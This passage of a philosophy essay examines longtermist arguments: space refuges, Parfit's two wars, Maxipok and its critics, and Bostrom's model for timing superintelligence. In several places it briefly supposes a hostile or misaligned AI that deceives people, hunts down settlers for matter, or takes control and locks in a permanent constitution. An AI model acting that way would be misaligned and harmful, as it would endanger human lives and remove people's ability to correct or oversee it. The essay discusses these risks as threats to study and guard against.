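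Another reader of Rendall's essay replies that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could also send armed probes. A probe is far easier to send than a group of colonists, and today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks the settlers might see the probe coming, and that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. But an AI that wanted all available matter for its own projects would have a reason to go after them. Isolation might therefore protect settlers from an AI that spread by deceiving people, but not from one determined to expand.

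An isolated settlement must also be completely self-sufficient. Rendall imagines that some settlements might give up modern technology and survive for a long time, but any that did so on Mars or the Moon would soon run out of air.

Much greater distances would offer better protection. Ćirković has argued that people spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began in another star system. Thorstad replies that people will not spread that far for many millennia, which is too late to make the time of perils short. At the speed of Voyager 1, one of the fastest spacecraft ever launched, reaching the nearest star would take about 75,000 years.

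### New weapons and wars

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that expansion into space could make humanity less safe. Deudney, whom Rendall quotes, compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The settlements would be small and far apart, with weapons powerful enough to destroy any of them. Ordinary ships could also be used as weapons. A 100-tonne ship hitting a Moon base at 12 kilometers per second would release as much energy as 1,700 tons of explosive.

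Torres expects settlers to adapt to different worlds until they become separate species with their own religions and politics. They would then fight one another, or at least live in constant fear of attack. Torres compares this to life without a government as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described it.

Ćirković answers that war between stars would rarely make sense. An attacker would take years to arrive, giving the defenders time to prepare, and they could destroy whatever the attacker wanted to seize. Undefended resources would be easier to take. Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take all the energy in more than 3,000 suns. He adds that people will probably become more diverse even if they stay on Earth, where they could attack each other more easily, and that preventing this diversity would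 require repression.

These are good replies about war between stars, but Deudney is mainly concerned with the solar system, where attackers might need only days or months to reach their targets. Ćirković himself calls message delays of minutes or hours "rather trivial" for a civilization. Such delays might let one government keep the peace across the solar system, but they would also let a hostile AI spread through it.

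More settlements could also mean more chances to invent something that threatens all of them. Suppose each settlement has a 0.1% chance per century of creating such a danger. The risk to everyone is then 0.1% with one settlement and about 10% with a hundred. In the earlier formula, c would rise with n, so settlements that protected people from local disasters could still leave humanity less safe overall.

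### Shelters on Earth

Stoner joked that the dinosaurs died out for lack of blankets, not a space program. After the asteroid hit, Earth still had breathable air and was much easier to live on than Mars is now. Anyone who could build a self-sufficient town on Mars could probably build one underground or in Antarctica for far less money.

If SpaceX could land a tonne of cargo on Mars for $1 million and each settler needed 20 tonnes, delivering the equipment for 10,000 people would cost $200 billion, excluding the cost of making it. NASA spent about $2.7 billion on Perseverance, which weighs about a tonne. Shelters for 10,000 people on Earth would cost $10 billion, even at a generous $1 million per person, and builders could finish them within years.

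Shelters could protect people from asteroids, nuclear winter and many pandemics. A distant settlement would be better if the danger lasted longer than a shelter's supplies, for example if mirror bacteria spread through the world's soil and water. Gottlieb therefore thinks Mars would cover more threats, and he notes that other researchers have questioned how well shelters would work. Settlers would also live in their refuge all the time, whereas people might abandon a shelter after several quiet decades. Ćirković supports both shelters and settlements, and acknowledges that people have not yet seriously settled even Antarctica.

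The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and several colleagues also point out that if civilization on Earth perished, a settlement would directly benefit only the settlers and their descendants. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, compares this objection to asking whom a lifeboat is for, and argues that nobody would doubt that eradicating smallpox benefited humanity as a whole. But eradicating smallpox protected people everywhere, while a settlement on Mars would do nothing for the billions who died on Earth. If a dollar spent on preventing pandemics reduced extinction risk as much as a dollar spent on Mars, preventing pandemics would be the better choice, because it would save those people too.

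## Why survival is put before particular values for the future

The last step of the time of perils argument is that survival should come before any particular vision of what the future should contain. This goes further than saying that the deaths of billions would be terrible, which few people dispute. Philosophers have given several separate reasons for putting survival first, and someone can reject one and still accept the others.

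### Parfit's two wars

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as a 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books recounts. With today's population, the second war would kill 82 million more people than the first. But it would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Parfit thought this loss far outweighed all the deaths. The journalist Jonathan Schell had made a similar point in 1982, when he called the extinction of such a young species "a death in the cradle".

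The comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war would recover. Let L be the value of the lives of everyone alive now, F the value of all later generations, and q the chance that the survivors rebuild civilization. The first war then costs 0.99L + (1 − q)F compared with peace, and the second costs a further 0.01L + qF. The second amount is larger when

(2q − 1)F > 0.98L.

If the survivors have a 90% chance of recovering, Parfit's conclusion holds as long as F is more than about 1.2 times L, so it does not require trillions of future people. But if the chance is below one half, the first war does more of the damage, however valuable the future would have been, because it has probably already destroyed that future. Since nobody has identified anything that would permanently stop 82 million survivors from rebuilding, Parfit's assumption looks reasonable.

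### Astronomical waste and Maxipok

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives an idea of how large F might be. It starts from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run minds like ours, the loss would be far greater, at about 10³⁸ lives per century of delay.

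Bostrom concluded from these figures that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the potential well-being, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. The online encyclopedia entry *astronomical waste* distinguishes the strict meaning of the phrase, the loss from delay, from many writers' use of it for the loss from extinction.

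Bostrom later condensed this reasoning into Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is attractive partly because people can work to prevent a pandemic without first deciding which of countless possible futures would be best.

Thorstad's calculations show that the value of reducing this century's risk depends on whether the danger will end, as well as on how large the future could be. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books raised a different objection, which philosophers call the argument from excessive sacrifice. If every century is worth V and the risk stays at one in six, the future is worth about 6V. Permanently halving the risk doubles this to 12V, and removing every human-made danger raises it to about 10,000V. As people become safer,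 they have a longer future to protect, so they should apparently pay more for extra safety, and the reviewer saw no point short of bankruptcy at which the payments would stop.

The calculation assumes that people today can lower the risk in every future century, which they probably cannot. They also spend so little on prevention now that they could spend far more without hardship. The reviewer considered Ord's practical proposals reasonable and inexpensive. The objection counts against any theory that requires people to maximize the value of the future no matter how much they must sacrifice. But most moral views limit how much anyone has to sacrifice, and a person who accepts such a limit can still consider extinction the worst disaster.

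### Reasons that do not depend on future generations

The simplest reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill everyone alive. Suppose a program lowers the chance of imminent extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, it saves an average of 8.2 million lives, or about 330 million years of life if each person has 40 years left. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programs save a year of life for $100, so this program would be as cost-effective as those if it cost about $33 billion. It would be worth less if the disaster were many decades away, because many people alive today would have died by then.

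The loss of present lives is a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it does not set extinction apart from other catastrophes that kill most people. If only present lives count, a war that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason that does single out extinction. He imagined that everyone alive could expect a normal lifespan, but that humanity would end soon afterwards, for example because people had become infertile. He thought that most of us would still find this profoundly depressing. Looking for a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions would lose much of its point, though friendship and games would keep their value. Traditions would also suffer, since people who teach a language or maintain a temple usually hope that others will continue after them.

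It is unclear how far into the future this concern reaches. The reviewer mentions the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. Few people share his despair. The reviewer concludes that we should protect enough of the future to give our own projects a chance of success, and that later generations will be responsible for the rest. That goal would still justify considerable effort against a danger expected within the next century or two.

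However, someone who wants a project or tradition to continue may not put survival ahead of particular values. A person devoted to a religion might see little point in a future where everyone had forgotten it.

### Correcting mistakes and agreeing on survival

Extinction would permanently end humanity's chance to correct mistaken values. People today may be making moral mistakes as serious as the acceptance of slavery in earlier centuries. Someone who is unsure what the future should contain can therefore help humanity survive and leave the decision to better-informed descendants. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

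Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and extinction is worth 0. Survival is then worth 0 on average. But if people in a bad future could recognize that it was bad and end it, that future would be worth 0 instead of −100, and survival would be worth 50 on average.

Survival is also a goal that people with opposed ideals can share. Suppose two countries each value a future shaped by their own ideals at 100 and one shaped by their rival's at zero, and each has an even chance of prevailing. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.5 points to each. If one country instead raises its own chance of prevailing from 50% to 51%, it gains about 1 point, and the other loses as much. Each country therefore has reason to resist the other's campaign for influence but not measures that keep everyone alive. The United States, China and Russia could more easily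 agree to avoid ending the world than agree on which institutions should govern it permanently.

Agreement on preventing extinction breaks down when people think a rival's victory would be worse. During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than red". If each country in the example valued the other's future at −100, survival would be worth nothing to either. People who agree on preventing extinction can also disagree about other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, which its supporters would consider a success.

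### The case against Maxipok

The most important recent challenge to putting survival first comes from MacAskill and Assadi (2026), who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they argue that people can also improve the futures in which humanity survives, and that this may do as much good as making survival more likely.

They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which people waste the same time or money. The action's value is

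(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The gain from an action has two parts. Its existential impact is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and its trajectory impact is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the danger of this with a choice about world government. In their example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove this risk but make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future without such a government is worth 1, refusing it gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. The government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so it makes things worse overall.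 Under Maxipok, one should still accept it, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The example works only if the danger is brief. If the same 1% risk returned every century, humanity would have only a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without the government. Accepting a government that removed the risk each time would then be slightly better, if nearly all the future's value lay after those six centuries. A short time of perils therefore strengthens the case against accepting a permanent loss of freedom in exchange for safety.

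Maxipok would still be right in general if almost every likely future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. An action could then do a great deal of good only by moving humanity from a nearly worthless future to a near-best one, which is much the same as preventing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom suggested something similar when he wrote that many sufficiently good civilizations might eventually approach the best course.

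Such convergence might happen because very rich people run out of useful things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible. People may also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favorite god. An immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or could refuse to listen to arguments that might change their mind.

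Another defense of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit that most decent civilizations would nearly reach. If a hundred billion happy, free people lived at peace, with nature restored on Earth, few of us would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But badness seems to have no similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then vary enormously in how bad they are. Worse for Maxipok, the stars within reach could hold so much suffering that even a minute chance of the worst future would outweigh all the good ones, and extinction would look desirable.

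Dichotomy could also be true if the best uses of resources were thousands of times better than ordinary ones, because any civilization that failed to pursue them would be almost worthless by comparison. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Yet most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments they have known to three days of the best possible experience followed by years that were neither good nor bad. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this defense.

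They think Dichotomy probably fails in any case, because different groups may control different parts of space. If half of them used their share well and half wasted it, the future would be about half as good as the best one. They also argue that someone unsure whether futures fall into two groups should generally expect a range of values in between.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that AI could give some events short of an existential catastrophe permanent effects. They are responding to a possible defense of Maxipok, which holds that such events eventually stop mattering, as the effects of most wars and kings have faded. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly and check the copies against stored originals, so its goals might never drift. The first groups to settle distant star systems might also be able to hold them forever against much stronger attackers. MacAskill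 and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, though they offer no calculation.

### How defenders of Maxipok reply

Critics have replied that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger principle than Bostrom's. In MacAskill and Assadi's version, when the stakes for the distant future are highest, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Replacing it would require another rule that works better in practice, and the world government example does not provide one.

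Critics also suggest a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent arrangements that would take humanity away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. Such arrangements would be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of Maxipok. A loss that large is plausible under a brutal world dictatorship, but less so in a peaceful world that divides its resources badly.

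A more technical reply is that if the future were divided among very many groups, its total value would be predictable. If each of a thousand groups had an even chance of using its share perfectly or wasting it, the total would almost always be between 45% and 55% of the best possible. People would then gain most by ensuring that humanity survived until the division. But this conclusion does not follow if people can influence all the groups beforehand. Raising each group's chance of using its share well from 50% to 55% would make the whole future a tenth better.

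The first reply is the most persuasive, because people have to be able to follow a rule. It is hard to know whether a pandemic program has reduced extinction risk by a given amount, but harder to know whether a constitution will improve life in a million years.

As an alternative, MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Besides extinction, these could include the legal rights of conscious AI systems, the ownership of resources in space and the design of the first global government. The 0.1% threshold is useful only if people can estimate such effects, and no one has shown that they can do so reliably.

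### Survival multiplied by flourishing

A simpler model shows how much could be at stake. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as

value = survival × flourishing.

Survival is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. MacAskill uses illustrative figures close to his own views, 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing. Multiplying them gives a future worth, on average, 8% of the best feasible one.

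Removing all the risk would raise this from 8% to 10%. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%. Perfect survival would add 2 percentage points and perfect flourishing would add 72, or 36 times as much. The table shows how this ratio changes with the assumptions. The first two rows apply MacAskill's formula to more optimistic views of flourishing, and the others give his own figures.

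| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to perfect survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

The result therefore depends heavily on the low figure for flourishing. MacAskill defends it by arguing that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. He compares reaching one to sailing to a remote island, which is hard if the island is small and the crew disagree about where it is. A world free of poverty, war and disease might still fall far short of the best if, for example, it mistreated vast numbers of conscious AI systems. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous world would already have most of the value available would choose a figure nearer 80%, at which the two problems are equally large.

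The contrast between survival and flourishing is also less sharp than the word "survival" suggests. If humanity's potential means the best feasible future, a world stuck forever at 10% of that future's value has suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its people are content. MacAskill counts that world as surviving, so some of what he calls work on flourishing would count as reducing existential risk under the usual definition.

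The formula assumes that survival and flourishing are independent, but they may be linked. A world that barely avoids extinction is probably less well coordinated than one that was never in danger, so its future may be worse. If the level of flourishing in worlds that need saving would be only 5%, saving them is worth half as much as the simple calculation gives. MacAskill takes this point from Trammell and sees it as another reason to work on flourishing. He also thinks such work is more neglected than work on survival, because most people already want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families.

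The main weakness of the argument is tractability, which is how much progress people can make with a given effort. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view and says only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark" as work on survival. The figure of 36 compares two complete solutions, but nobody can achieve either. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth as much as raising flourishing from 10% to 10.0125%, but nobody knows how to produce or measure even such a small increase in flourishing.

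People who try to raise flourishing might lower it by mistake. Suppose a campaign to change humanity's values has a 55% chance of raising flourishing by one percentage point and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount. On average, it raises flourishing by only a tenth of a percentage point. Work on survival, such as research on dangerous viruses, can also backfire, but the goal of avoiding extinction is much less doubtful than the choice of which values should shape the distant future.

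MacAskill's recommendations take account of this doubt. He warns that it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the future. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions only after careful thought. Viatopia puts survival first but adds conditions for what survivors should be able to do next. Preventing any one group from using AI to take over the world, for instance, would help both to ensure survival and to meet those conditions.

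### If only existing people count

Person-affecting views hold that morality is about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On these views, nobody loses anything by never being born, so extinction is bad only because of what it does to everyone else. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. He thought this harm was in the same range as those of poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but not overriding. He also noted that if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy far more advanced technology, they would have reason to want it soon.

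In 2026 he worked out what this means for AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which would mean an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy when

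(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

Safety research can reduce the risk while people wait, so delaying the launch is an option besides launching now or never. But in his basic model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years, and the launch would still carry a 19% chance of killing everyone. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, it would be worth waiting over 10 million years to reduce that chance by one percentage point. The results differ so much because *Astronomical Waste* counts future generations and his basic model does not.

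In Bostrom's refined model, longer delays are often best if people care less about years further in the future. Giving priority to the worst-off favors shorter delays, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

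He does not treat these results as a policy recommendation. In a note introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to study the question from the viewpoint of minimizing existential risk, but left this for future work.

The 97% limit is a poor guide even to what existing people want. Bostrom himself notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Many parents want their children to outlive them, and many people want the world to continue after their own deaths. If Scheffler's argument is right, such wishes are central to what makes life worthwhile. A person-affecting view that counted these wishes would permit much less risk, though it would still give extinction less weight than one that also counted the loss of all later generations.

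### If suffering counts for more

According to suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. People who hold these views worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An empty universe contains no such suffering, so on these views survival may not be good at all.

Whether a future would be good overall depends partly on how much more suffering counts than happiness. In a draft estimate mentioned in *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives suffering and other bad things about four to ten times the weight of good ones. At a weight of four, a future would be bad overall if suffering made up more than a fifth of all experience, assuming happiness and suffering were equally intense. At a weight of ten, the threshold would be one-eleventh. On the most extreme views, no amount of happiness could compensate for a single life of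 torment, so the future would almost certainly be bad.

One reply is that a future with enormous numbers of miserable lives is unlikely, because people could choose to end such lives. But animals, prisoners and conscious AI systems might not have that choice. MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce, but he is far from certain.

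People who focus on suffering need not want extinction to become more likely. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay written from this perspective, explicitly rejects that conclusion and recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. MacAskill recommends the same for different reasons, so the two sides can cooperate on some problems, such as preventing an AI system with cruel or indifferent goals from taking control.

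### When survivors cannot correct mistakes

The essay's main argument is about option value. To correct a terrible future, people would have to recognize that it was terrible, care enough to change it and have the power to do so. If they met all three conditions, their future would probably not have become so terrible. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. Such agents would make worse decisions than people today.

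Survival was worth 50 in the earlier example because people could end every bad future. It would be worth 5 if they could end only one in ten, and nothing if they could end none.

Lock-in is the clearest way to lose this ability. If an AI system enforced a permanent constitution, people could not correct the constitution even if nearly everyone came to see it as a mistake. Settling space could have a similar effect. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in the essay, warns that if people spread to other stars before thinking carefully about their values, the distances may prevent them from acting together later. Space settlements could therefore protect humanity from a local disaster but also make a moral disaster harder to reverse.

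Lukas Gloor, another writer quoted in the essay, argues that option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important, because our descendants will know more than we do and may discover considerations that change our view of the worst risks. But option value is also a reason to preserve people's ability to change course. If the danger is temporary, governments can write the strictest safety measures so that they expire unless later legislators renew them. A permanent authority might reduce the risk of extinction further, but it could also leave survivors unable to correct its mistakes.
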